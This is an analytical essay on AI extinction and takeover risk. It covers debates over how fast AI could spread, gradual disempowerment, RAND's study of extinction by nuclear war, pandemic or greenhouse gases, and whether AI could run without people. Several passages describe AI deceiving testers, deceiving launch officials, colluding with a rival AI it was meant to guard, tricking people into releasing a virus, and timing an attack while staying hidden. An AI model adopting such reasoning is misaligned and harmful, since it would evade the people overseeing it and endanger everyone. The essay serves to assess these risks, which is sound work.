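*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that learning from experience might also get faster. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit group behind *AI 2027*. Teenagers learn to drive within months, practising only now and then, and the quickest can cope after ten to twenty hours of driving. The group concludes that self-driving cars took decades because the AI learned too little from each example, a weakness that later systems need not share. The comparison somewhat favours teenagers, who have already spent years learning to see and move. Still, it shows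 that learning to drive does not inherently take two decades.

The formula also assumes a fixed project, but an attacker could choose a different one. If a plan would take people a year and 95% of that was thinking, an AI that thought fast enough could carry it out in under three weeks. Every plan takes some minimum time, but the average duration of large projects is weak evidence of how long the shortest workable plan would take. Estimating that requires knowledge of the biology and engineering involved.

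### An AI that does not ask permission

Theories of diffusion describe people who decide whether to adopt a product and who mostly obey the law. A hostile AI would not seek planning permission or need every hospital to reorganise around it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 got in without Hugging Face having adopted them. Walsh's paper clip factories are easy to obstruct because they are enormous and visible. But the same article mentions researchers at Stanford University who sent genetic sequences to a mail-order laboratory and got new viruses back, which involved no conspicuous site for protesters to block.

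Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion, because millions of people can have a tool and hardly use it. They are right about productivity, but an AI that wanted control might need only deployment. An assistant with access to a company's email and bank account has that access whether or not the staff find it useful. The 2025 essay allows for a similar case, in which an AI agent controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale, but treats it mainly as a danger of letting one company become too powerful.

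The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest adopters set the pace and that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but their doctors began asking ChatGPT for advice without waiting for approval. In the group's scenario, only AI companies, governments and armed forces have to adopt AI early. AI companies already use their newest systems, know how to use them well and face little regulation. Sarma and colleagues judge that the adoption figures available by April 2026 fit either view, because people took up chatbots very quickly but the economy as a whole showed little effect.

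The group accepts that factories and robots face higher barriers, though it expects AI to help with both the engineering and the paperwork. In a podcast interview with Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that a superintelligence could get around a shortage of skilled builders by coaching unskilled workers over their phones. This would work only as fast as the AI could learn skilled workers' tacit knowledge, and the unskilled workers would have to cooperate.

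Military AI is a serious gap in the normal technology argument. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave it out because it involves secret capabilities and needs its own analysis. Armed forces already own weapons, so an AI inside a command system would not have to build any. *AI is not normal technology* points out that the US armed forces already use AI widely and the Pentagon has asked for unrestricted access to Anthropic's leading model for all lawful purposes. An argument about how slowly hospitals and courts adopt AI does not apply to an organisation that may feel it has to move before its enemies do.

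Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a capable AI must still acquire power in a world with defenders. They would concentrate on preventing that, whereas people who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone could keep a very capable system from gaining power, and so concentrate on giving it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor say that organisations trust a system with important work only after it has done well at less important work. For example, if a robot told to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of a factory. Defenders, who would have AI of their own, can also restrict each system to the access its job requires, monitor what it does, and protect the things it might attack, for example by screening orders for the materials of biological weapons.

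The robot example holds for a system that is merely stupid, but one that understood it was being tested would pay for the paper clips. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem", which developers can handle by testing models, examining their internals and using several layers of defence. The AI Futures Project doubts that organisations act properly even on failures they can see. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update that nobody had tested. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it for facts.

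The AI Futures Project also thinks ordinary computer security is the wrong model. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will probably stop any attacker except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and that nothing will stop Mossad. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about whether their own staff are loyal. The group thinks AI developers should worry about the loyalty of their AI systems in the same way, because adding more AI to the defense doesn't help if that AI is disloyal too. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems are supposed to guard against each other but strike a deal instead.

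Mossad, however, has trained agents, a budget and a state behind it. An AI would have to gather equivalent resources, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to interrupt it while it does so. The disagreement is therefore sharpest about the early stages, when an AI would still depend on people who could refuse to help.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will never be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most debates. That is weak evidence against the prediction, since people risk nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticized similar tests for this reason, including one in which the most people stood to lose was a £20 bonus. But a hostile AI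 might not need this kind of persuasion, because it could pay people a fair wage for work that looked harmless.

### Whether slow change would be safe

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article in Asterisk, describes the two camps' disagreement about speed. *AI 2027* predicts continuous progress that accelerates rapidly once AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual improvement from year to year. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people might still slowly lose control of the world, or even die out. Walsh thinks the most likely route to the end of humanity is gradual, with AI destroying jobs, filling the news with falsehoods and dividing people politically until society can no longer support human life on any scale.

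In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this slow build-up of smaller harms accumulative existential risk, as opposed to decisive risk such as an open takeover by a superintelligence. The harms weaken political and economic institutions until society cannot recover from a shock it would once have survived. Suppose that years of AI-made propaganda have destroyed trust in a government, and then a cyberattack cuts off the electricity in winter. The blackout might be survivable if people still followed official instructions, but the loss of trust makes the attack much more damaging.

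Narayanan and Kapoor say their own worries roughly match the accumulative kind, but they think such harms are unlikely to be existential. They add that Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on attackers, whereas they worry about companies pursuing profit in the usual way. Social collapse is also far from extinction. States have collapsed many times, and most of their inhabitants survived.

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, a route that needs no attackers. Institutions serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because governments need taxpayers and soldiers and companies need workers. If AI does the work, institutions lose much of their reason to look after anyone. Changes in one area then encourage changes in others. A company that earns its money with AI can pay for lobbying that leads to laws making it easier to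 replace workers, and AI can write most of what people read about those laws. Each decision may be sensible for the person who makes it, but the eventual loss of human influence could still be irreversible, even if no AI broke a rule.

One objection is that this process would move power from some people to others rather than to machines. The owners of the data centres would still control the computers, and they could take the AI's advice and still make the decisions themselves. Defenders of the argument reply that owners who stopped to think would lose to competitors who let the AI decide. They add that presidents and chief executives already have less freedom than it seems, because their institutions reward some choices and punish others. This reply is plausible for companies in a fierce market, but less convincing for a government with no close rival, which could take longer to decide.

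Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute makes the related claim that a tool gives power to its user, but AI increasingly absorbs power as it becomes more autonomous (summarised by Clark, 2025, in *Import AI 435*). Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. *AI is not normal technology* cites chess as a warning against this view. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer, which he said could beat the strongest computer playing alone. By about 2013, the human no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that chess rewards speed of calculation, but most real work does not.

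Soares and Yudkowsky think the speed of AI development makes little difference to how it ends. "Our predictions are about endpoints, not pathways," they write in *What if AI is developed only slowly*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI might become truly dangerous in six months, or the field might stall for six years waiting for an idea that then takes another six to mature. Either way, they argue, AI would keep improving and people could not keep up. They think the point of no return comes when some group of AIs could take the planet's resources for itself. After that, they expect things to go badly unless part of that group cares deeply about people.

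Since this claim gives no date, evidence that power grids are slow to build cannot refute it. But it assumes that, in the years before that moment, nobody learns how to give AI the right goals, keeps it from getting into such a position, or persuades the world to stop building it. The more years there are, the more chances people have to do one of those things.

The value of the extra time depends on whether people notice the damage, know what caused it and can still act. Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of success and failure. American steamboat, meatpacking and early airline companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Among self-driving car companies, Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit, while the more careful Waymo did well. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media recommendation systems do, and regulators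 have been slow to act. Gradual disempowerment would resemble social media more than a car crash, because there would be no single accident to investigate and many people would be making money from the process.

The AI Futures Project adds climate change, antibiotic resistance, government debt and the cost of housing, which are all slow problems that earlier generations could have done more about. It still agrees that time helps. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slow even without such a plan, but the AI Futures Project thinks the delay will happen only if people choose it.

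## Feasibility analysis: could AI kill everyone, and how quickly?

In 2025, RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to work out what an AI would have to do to kill every human. Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have.

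In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes how the team looked for ways an AI could wipe out humanity using each of three dangers often called existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change. They did not ask whether an AI would want to. They also excluded disasters that would end civilisation but leave survivors, who might rebuild it.

The hypothesis meets Heidy Khlaaf's demand for claims that evidence could prove wrong, because a single convincing scenario would have refuted it. But the word "conclusively" makes it rather hard to refute, since a scenario could be plausible enough to worry a government without meeting that standard.

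*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a good reason to analyse extinction separately from other disasters. For harm from an AI to cause extinction, the harm has to spread, attempts to stop it have to fail, and the survivors have to be unable to keep themselves alive. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. If an AI shut down every bank in the world, that would show that harm can spread, but not that subsistence farmers in Ethiopia would die of it.

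### Nuclear war

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The RAND team concluded that these probably could not kill everyone, even if an AI managed to launch all of them. People often assume that they could, and the CNN story on Scripps News repeats the assumption.

People are too spread out for nuclear explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland with radiation. The remaining danger is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. But Vermeer writes that even if an AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires might produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

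*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews estimates of how many people a nuclear war would kill. In one estimate, a war between the United States and Russia kills more than five billion people and leaves about three billion alive. Another team expects less soot and a milder outcome. Some scholars think groups of people would survive even an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, though others disagree.

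Others are more pessimistic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* compares nuclear winter to the end of the dinosaurs, though it predicts that most humans would die, not all. In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* named nuclear war and malicious use of AI as the two threats with "extinction potential" this century. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the commission expects famine to affect every region, including those far from the fighting. That is a good reason to expect deaths everywhere, but even a terrible famine can leave survivors. The commission had less evidence about AI. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* describes the AI estimates as theoretical, because no malicious AI event has yet happened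 on a global scale.

A nuclear attack would be quick, because a long-range missile takes about half an hour to reach its target and the attacker would not have to build anything. The resulting famine would last for years. An AI would first have to get the weapons fired, and the RAND team considered three ways this might happen: a government could give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI could deceive the officials who make them, or it could seize control. The team thought that existing safeguards prevent this, but that connecting AI to launch decisions could change that, as the Los Angeles Times notes.

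Killing everyone with nuclear weapons would probably take more and bigger bombs than exist today. According to The Debrief, Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, told a panel that a country could plausibly build such an arsenal if it really wanted to. But the world's arsenals took about four decades to reach their peak of more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, so a build-up on that scale would be slow and hard to hide.

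### Disease and the people it would miss

Suppose there are N people, a share c of them catch a disease, and a share f of those who catch it die. The number of survivors is

N × (1 − c × f).

Here are the results for a population of 8.3 billion.

| Share who catch it | Share of those who die | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 83 million |
| 100% | 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | About 9.1 million |
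| 99.9% | 100% | 8.3 million |
| 99.9999% | 100% | 8,300 |

The RAND team calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and it thinks even a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. If one person in a thousand never catches the disease, millions survive however deadly it is. An attacker would therefore gain more from reaching everyone than from making the disease deadlier.

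Who survives also matters. People who never caught the disease would have a much better chance of carrying on than those who recovered from it. They would mostly be in groups, on islands or in remote valleys, with their families, tools and food supplies, while those who recovered would be scattered, with about five in a town of 50,000.

RAND's researchers judged that a disease could probably be designed to have a death rate close to 100%, and that an AI could make it spread quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they heard about it. An AI would have to find and kill those people by other means while its own power supply was failing. The researchers predicted that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" (quoted in The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). They could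 not determine whether a pandemic was a likely route to extinction, but did not rule it out.

No event in history has come close to these death rates worldwide. The 1918 influenza killed 1% to 5% of the world's population. By one estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, epidemics after European colonisation killed about 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. The same death rate worldwide would leave 830 million people alive. Natural diseases are a limited guide to engineered ones, however. Some experts consider extinction from an engineered disease extremely unlikely, while Toby Ord puts the chance as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century.

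A pandemic could kill most of its victims within months. Covid-19 reached most countries within about three months of its discovery. An AI attacker would need a laboratory and either human help or very capable robots. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told CNN he could easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking somebody into making and releasing a virus. Laboratory trials can test part of that claim. If Larsen is right, starting the pandemic would need hardly any new infrastructure, but reaching the last survivors would require vehicles, fuel and machines that worked without people.

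An attacker could also combine methods, so that no single one had to kill everyone. The RAND report adds that a small, weakened population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. People might then die out centuries after the attack, in which case the extinction would not be sudden.

### Strong greenhouse gases

Climate change came closest to refuting RAND's hypothesis. If AI only sped up ordinary global warming, people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and some of them stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. RAND estimated that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable.

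Unlike a disease, extreme heat would reach the islands and remote valleys too. The amount of gas needed is uncertain because scientists do not know precisely how strongly the climate responds. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, and feedbacks such as methane from thawing ground could add more.

Making the gas would be slow. The world makes a little over 400 million tonnes of plastic a year. If 300 million tonnes of gas were required, a secret industry a twentieth the size of the plastics industry would need about fifteen years to make it. A bigger industry would finish sooner but be harder to hide. The planet would then take decades to warm fully, since the oceans absorb heat slowly.

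This would require chemical plants, raw materials, electricity and, for now, a large workforce. Monitoring stations would detect the gas once it escaped into the air, so the AI would have to keep production secret until it had made enough. RAND's team could not say how AI would be instrumental in this. A hostile government could attempt the same thing without AI, and would also have to hide the factories.

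### What an AI would need

The team derived four requirements from the three cases. An AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control key physical systems, be able to persuade people and conceal its actions, and be able to keep running without human support. Vermeer says an AI lacking any one of these would fail. He also thinks it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

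An AI's objective adds no time to an attack, but it affects when the AI would act. An AI that wanted everyone dead and did not care about its own survival could attack early, while one that wanted to survive would have to wait until it no longer needed people.

An AI might take minutes or decades to gain control of physical systems. Missile launch systems already exist, so breaking into them could have immediate effects. The factories needed for the greenhouse gas plan do not exist at the required scale.

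An AI could shorten a plan by deceiving or paying people to supply laboratories and labour. Longer plans are harder to conceal, which makes them risky for an attacker who can be stopped. If investigators have a 10% chance of discovering a plot in any given year, it has only about a 21% chance of staying secret for fifteen years. Real investigators might do better or worse, and they might not recognise what they found.

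Independence from people probably takes longest, since it means replacing the workers who run power stations and make chips. RAND's case for this requirement is strongest for pandemics, where the attacker has to pursue survivors after society collapses. It is weaker for greenhouse gases, which, once released, would keep heating the planet even if every computer stopped. An AI with no interest in surviving could therefore cause extinction this way without becoming self-sufficient, though it would still need human help to make the gas.

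### Taking control first

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to RAND by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, argues that the study uses the wrong threshold, because conquerors seldom begin by killing everybody. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. According to the reply, an AI that had gained control in a similar way could then kill the rest of humanity by any method it chose. It could order some people to kill others, or have them build weapons for an invented reason. The Observatory's representative adds that there would be "no hurry", since an AI that had won could have billions of years.

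The Dutch example is slightly weaker than it looks. The figure leaves out the soldiers who died in the four days of fighting before the surrender, and Allied armies drove the Germans out five years later, so the surrender was not permanent. Humanity would have no outside army to rescue it, but people who surrendered to an AI might still be running its power stations, and could rebel. The argument works only if the AI keeps control until it no longer needs them.

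A commenter objected that RAND had deliberately studied ways of killing everyone, so bringing in loss of control changes the question. That is a fair defence of the study, but the Observatory is right that people who read it to find out whether they are safe also need to know about the indirect route through loss of control. RAND's calculations about survivors assume that isolated communities can hide and recover. After a lasting takeover, they might have to do so for centuries, against an opponent that could keep looking for them.

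However, if an AI has no reason to hurry, extinction need not be sudden. It could come a week or a thousand years after the takeover, and the argument gives no reason to expect one over the other.

### Weapons nobody has thought of

Nate Soares thinks a superintelligence would develop its own weapons. If he is right, a study of known weapons misses the main danger. The Observatory likewise asks why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three dangers that RAND happened to study.

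This seriously limits what RAND can conclude. Examining three methods can show that one of them works, as the greenhouse gas case perhaps does, but it can't rule out other methods. Some may not have been thought of yet, just as nobody in 1900 would have listed nuclear weapons as a way to destroy a city.

Vermeer, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), replies that predictions of extinction are "prophecies" because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events unfold. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes a similar complaint using a standard formula in which risk is hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability. Everyone alive is exposed, but he says "AI" is too vague a description of the hazard for anyone to work out how vulnerable people are to it.

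The sceptics are right that an unknown weapon gives no basis for predicting a date, but such weapons may still be possible. The history of the atomic bomb gives some support to both sides. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and the first bomb exploded in July 1945, so a weapon that hardly anyone had imagined was built in under seven years. But even with some of the world's best scientists, it took an industrial programme with more than 100,000 workers.

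Even an unknown weapon would have to reach people on remote islands to cause extinction. The microscopic self-copying machines that Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines would kill everyone quickly if they could spread everywhere and multiply without a factory, but nobody has built anything like them or shown how long it would take to invent them.

### Extinction as a side effect

RAND's team says that none of its three scenarios could cause extinction by accident. Soares, however, mainly fears an accidental extinction in which AI systems with no interest in people make the planet uninhabitable while pursuing other goals. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats unintentional killing as a separate category, alongside deliberate killing by states, institutions, individuals or AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions large-scale changes to the Earth's environment as an example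 of what an indifferent AI might do.

A rough calculation suggests how quickly industrial growth could overheat the Earth. People use about 20 terawatts of energy (a terawatt is a trillion watts), and nearly all of it ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If industrial growth doubled energy use six times, the heat would equal about 1% of that sunlight, roughly as much extra heating as human greenhouse gases cause today. After ten doublings it would equal about 17%, and the Earth would become far hotter than it has ever been during human existence.

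If the machines' industry doubled every year, as Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate, it would cause this much warming ten years after it had grown as large as today's world economy. An industry that started at a thousandth of that size would first need ten years to reach it. The calculation assumes that the energy comes from nuclear reactions or solar panels in space, because panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway.

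*Why They Disagree* (2025) records one sceptic's argument that the Earth lacks the energy and materials for runaway growth, and that a system which destroys its surroundings also destroys itself. The point about energy has some force, since fossil fuels could not support ten doublings. But machines do not eat, so an AI could cover farmland with solar panels and data centres without harming itself. *AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz) describes a gradual version in which AI hoards the world's resources and deprives people of food, housing or medicine.

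An indifferent AI would have no reason to hunt down the last survivors, but it would also have no reason to stop building when the planet became too hot for them. People would see the factories spreading for years, so this route to extinction would work only if they had already lost the power to stop it.

### Which routes are both quick and complete

The durations below are rough estimates, measured from the start of the attack or expansion. The last column lists what has to be in place beforehand.

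| Route | Most people die within | Everyone dies within | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war with today's weapons | Years, if at all | Probably never | Control of launches |
| Pandemic alone | Months | Probably never | A laboratory and some help |
| Pandemic, then pursuit of survivors | Months | Months or years | Machines that work without people |
| Strong greenhouse gases | Decades | Decades or longer | Years of secret chemical production |
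| Uncontrolled industrial growth | Ten to twenty years | Perhaps somewhat longer | Factories that copy themselves, and lasting control |
| Unknown technology | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Of the methods researchers can describe, only a pandemic followed by hunting down the survivors could plausibly kill everyone within about a year. The AI would need many machines that could still search the planet after the people who run the power stations had died. An AI that already had these machines could act with very little warning, but otherwise it would first have to build them or persuade people to build them for another purpose.

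## Supply-chain analysis: could AI survive without people?

Machines that hunted down the last survivors would need electricity, spare parts and, eventually, new chips. People supply all of these today, and researchers disagree about how soon machines could supply their own.

### The self-destruction argument

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone today would doom itself too. Its argument starts with electricity. Data centres draw power from the grid, and people run its power stations, repair them and make the spare parts. Without staff, most of the grid would probably fail within days or weeks.

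If an AI managed to keep its power on, it would next run short of chips. Graphics processors, the chips that run most large AI models, last five to seven years, according to AI Impacts. Making new ones involves one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few companies, scattered around the world, can carry out each step. Much of their engineers' knowledge is tacit, learned through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

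AI Impacts accepts that a clever enough AI might work all this out for itself, but adds that the AI could not be sure without trying, and would be risking its whole future on skills it had never tested. Robots with perfect hands would not remove the doubt, since most people have good hands and cannot make a chip.

The AI could first practise running its own power grid and chip factory, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice this much more easily than a lie about its goals. This argument depends on the practice looking suspicious. If chip companies automate their factories to save money, AI systems will get that practice openly.

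A third possibility is that the AI forces or persuades the skilled workers to keep working until it has learned their jobs. All the relevant people, in many countries, would have to cooperate, which AI Impacts considers significantly harder to achieve than winning over a small, chosen group.

Finally, the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts concedes that its argument covers only an AI that must keep running to achieve long-term goals, but replies that an AI without such goals would also have less reason to seize resources and kill people. That is true of an AI that kills to gain power, but not of one that a suicidal person has instructed to kill everybody, and AI Impacts notes that some humans do commit murder-suicide.

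An AI might also blunder. The argument also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), and one reader there described an outcome more like a nuclear meltdown than a nuclear war. In this scenario, a system playing the part of an evil AI seizes computers, communications and power without thinking about the consequences. When it later needs maintenance, nobody is left to provide it. The reader suspects that an AI able to do great harm, but not able to avoid harming itself, may arrive sooner than a superintelligence. That seems plausible, but killing everyone is difficult even with good planning, so a blundering AI would be more likely to leave survivors.

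*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this dependence mathematically. It treats humans and AI systems as two populations, with shocks that occasionally damage the AI systems. If only people can repair the damage, an AI population that harms people also weakens its own ability to recover. Repeated shocks shrink it relative to humanity until it does too little harm to drive humans extinct. If the AI systems can restore themselves and grow fast enough without help, their numbers almost surely rise without limit, and people may flourish or decline. The model supports the self-destruction argument for gradual harm, but not for a single attack that killed everyone before the AI systems needed repairs.

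### What self-sufficiency requires

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, proposed the "self-sufficient AI population" as a milestone so that people could make forecasts about this dependence. It is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply and robots, that could make more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She prefers this milestone to "artificial general intelligence", a term so vague that people were already arguing about whether it had arrived.

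To survive without people, an AI would first need robots to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power stations, the power lines and the buildings that hold its chips.

The AI systems could first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. When those savings ran out, they would need more hardware. They would have to mine very pure quartz, which comes from a few specialised mines, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines. They would also have to build data centres, new power stations, and the robots that do all this work.

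Over a longer period, AI systems would have to find new sources of energy and materials as the old ones ran out. They would also have to cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can knock out power grids. Cotra says today's AI systems clearly lack the abilities to do all this.

Her definition requires endless growth, which is not necessary for the argument about extinction. An AI that could only keep a few data centres running for a century would not meet the definition but might still outlive humanity.

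The milestone also depends on what people have handed over to machines. An AI might be clever enough to run every power station, but if people were still doing the maintenance when they died, the robots to replace them might not exist. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the AI was good enough, because AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate. If a supplier lagged, an AI company could take over that part of the work itself. This argument is persuasive for companies that write software or design chips, but less so for mines and power grids, which are old and heavily regulated.

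Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She writes that AI systems could probably keep going for centuries if a plague killed everyone in early 2036.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three milestones toward full automation by what would happen to an industry's output if its human workers vanished. Today, output would fall to zero in every major industry. Farmers have far more machinery than a thousand years ago, but if nobody could farm, the tractors would stand still and everyone would starve.

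*Adequacy* comes when machines alone can first produce anything at all, however slowly and badly. *Parity* comes when an industry would lose more by removing its AI than by removing all its people, though people may still be much better at some important tasks. *Supremacy* comes when removing the people would increase output, as is already the case in chess.

She applies the three milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, from chip factories to power plants. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and may already have reached it. She expects parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. By then, she argues, AI systems could learn physical skills from far less data than current ones need, and reaching the same milestones in AI production would mainly require deploying the AI and making enough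 robots for it to operate. Most people who expect infrastructure to set the pace would dispute that last claim.

Adequacy in AI production is close to self-sufficiency, but not quite the same. A population of machines that could make a few chips without people would still shrink if its chips wore out faster than it made them. Adequacy would also be hard to observe. Cotra points out that nobody would hand research over to AI systems that were barely adequate, so AI could reach that point without anyone being sure it had. Similarly, no government would send all of a power grid's engineers home for a year to test whether the grid could run without them.

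### Ten years or fifty

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated Cotra's forecast with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, which Asterisk published in June 2026. Cotra still thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he saw a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

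Lee has reported on driverless cars and delivery robots, and has a strong intuition that such things take longer than anyone expects. He thinks that once there is a robot that can do everything a person can, it would take ten to twenty years to get to 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair. He does not think anyone is close to building that first robot.

One reason is that robots struggle to handle objects. They can dance because dancing is mostly physics that a computer can calculate. But picking something up without crushing it takes the right force, which a human hand judges with its many touch sensors. The interviewer, Clara Collier, summarised the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that engineers don't even have sensors that could record the signals a robot would need to learn from. She added that other sensors might make up for this, as radar and lidar (which measures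 distances with laser light) make up for the limits of cameras on driverless cars. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because their "brains" are bad. If she is right, better software could suddenly make existing robots far more useful.

Lee is even more concerned about wear. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades in all sorts of conditions and heal its own cuts. He compares the problem to building a bird. Aeroplanes outdo birds in several ways, but nobody knows how to make a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch.

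They also disagreed about tacit knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which setting stops a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replied that either companies will train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, or AI will become good enough at learning that it can start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee was not sure about the profits, because chip factories have probably automated most of their routine work already, and replacing the remaining staff would save wages but might not produce chips much faster. Cotra said the gain would come from building more factories, since the leading chipmaker, TSMC, cannot keep up with AI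 companies' demand and skilled staff are scarce outside Taiwan.

Cotra's first answer works only for knowledge that a company wants to automate and that workers are willing to share while they are still there. An AI that attacked before all this knowledge had been passed on would have to rely on trial and error while its existing chips slowly wore out.

Lee's best argument may be about the last 1% of tasks. For most jobs, a simple robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid and can do most of the work, provided a person fetches the parts and fixes the breakdowns. He therefore expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire a person for the rest and expand. An economy could be 99% automated and still need people on every continent, because someone has to be at the mine in Chile that supplies a factory's minerals, and others have to climb telephone poles or drag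 cables through crawl spaces.

Cotra asked whether an AI population could get by with only thousands of people to help its millions of machines. Lee thought it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, though he was unsure of the figure. Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agreed, but neither had a count to support this. Cotra would like someone to go through the supply chain step by step, record what people and machines each do, and then track how the number of people shrinks.

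Cotra and Lee each said what would suggest they were wrong. Cotra would move her date later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years, or if automation failed to spread through the production of chips and power. Lee would move his earlier if cheap, reliable humanoid robots multiplied quickly, even ones with clumsy hands, because factories could fit bigger knobs to their machines. If robotics advanced rapidly but companies bought few humanoids, he would see that as a sign that people were still hard to replace.

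### Counting the robots

During the debate Cotra mentioned a production rate of 10,000 humanoid robots a year. How long would it take to get from there to the tens of millions that might replace the people AI depends on? If the first year's output is a, and output is multiplied by g each year, the total built after n years is

a × (gⁿ − 1) ÷ (g − 1).

The upper half of the table starts from Cotra's figure. The lower half starts from 50,000, which is closer to actual production in 2026.

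| First year's output | Growth in output | Years to build 10 million | Years to build 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Doubles yearly | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| 10,000 | Quadruples yearly | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| 50,000 | Doubles yearly | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| 50,000 | Quadruples yearly | 4.6 | 6.3 |

The starting figure was already out of date when the debate appeared. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates about 16,000 humanoids for 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, but its count leaves out consumer and military robots.

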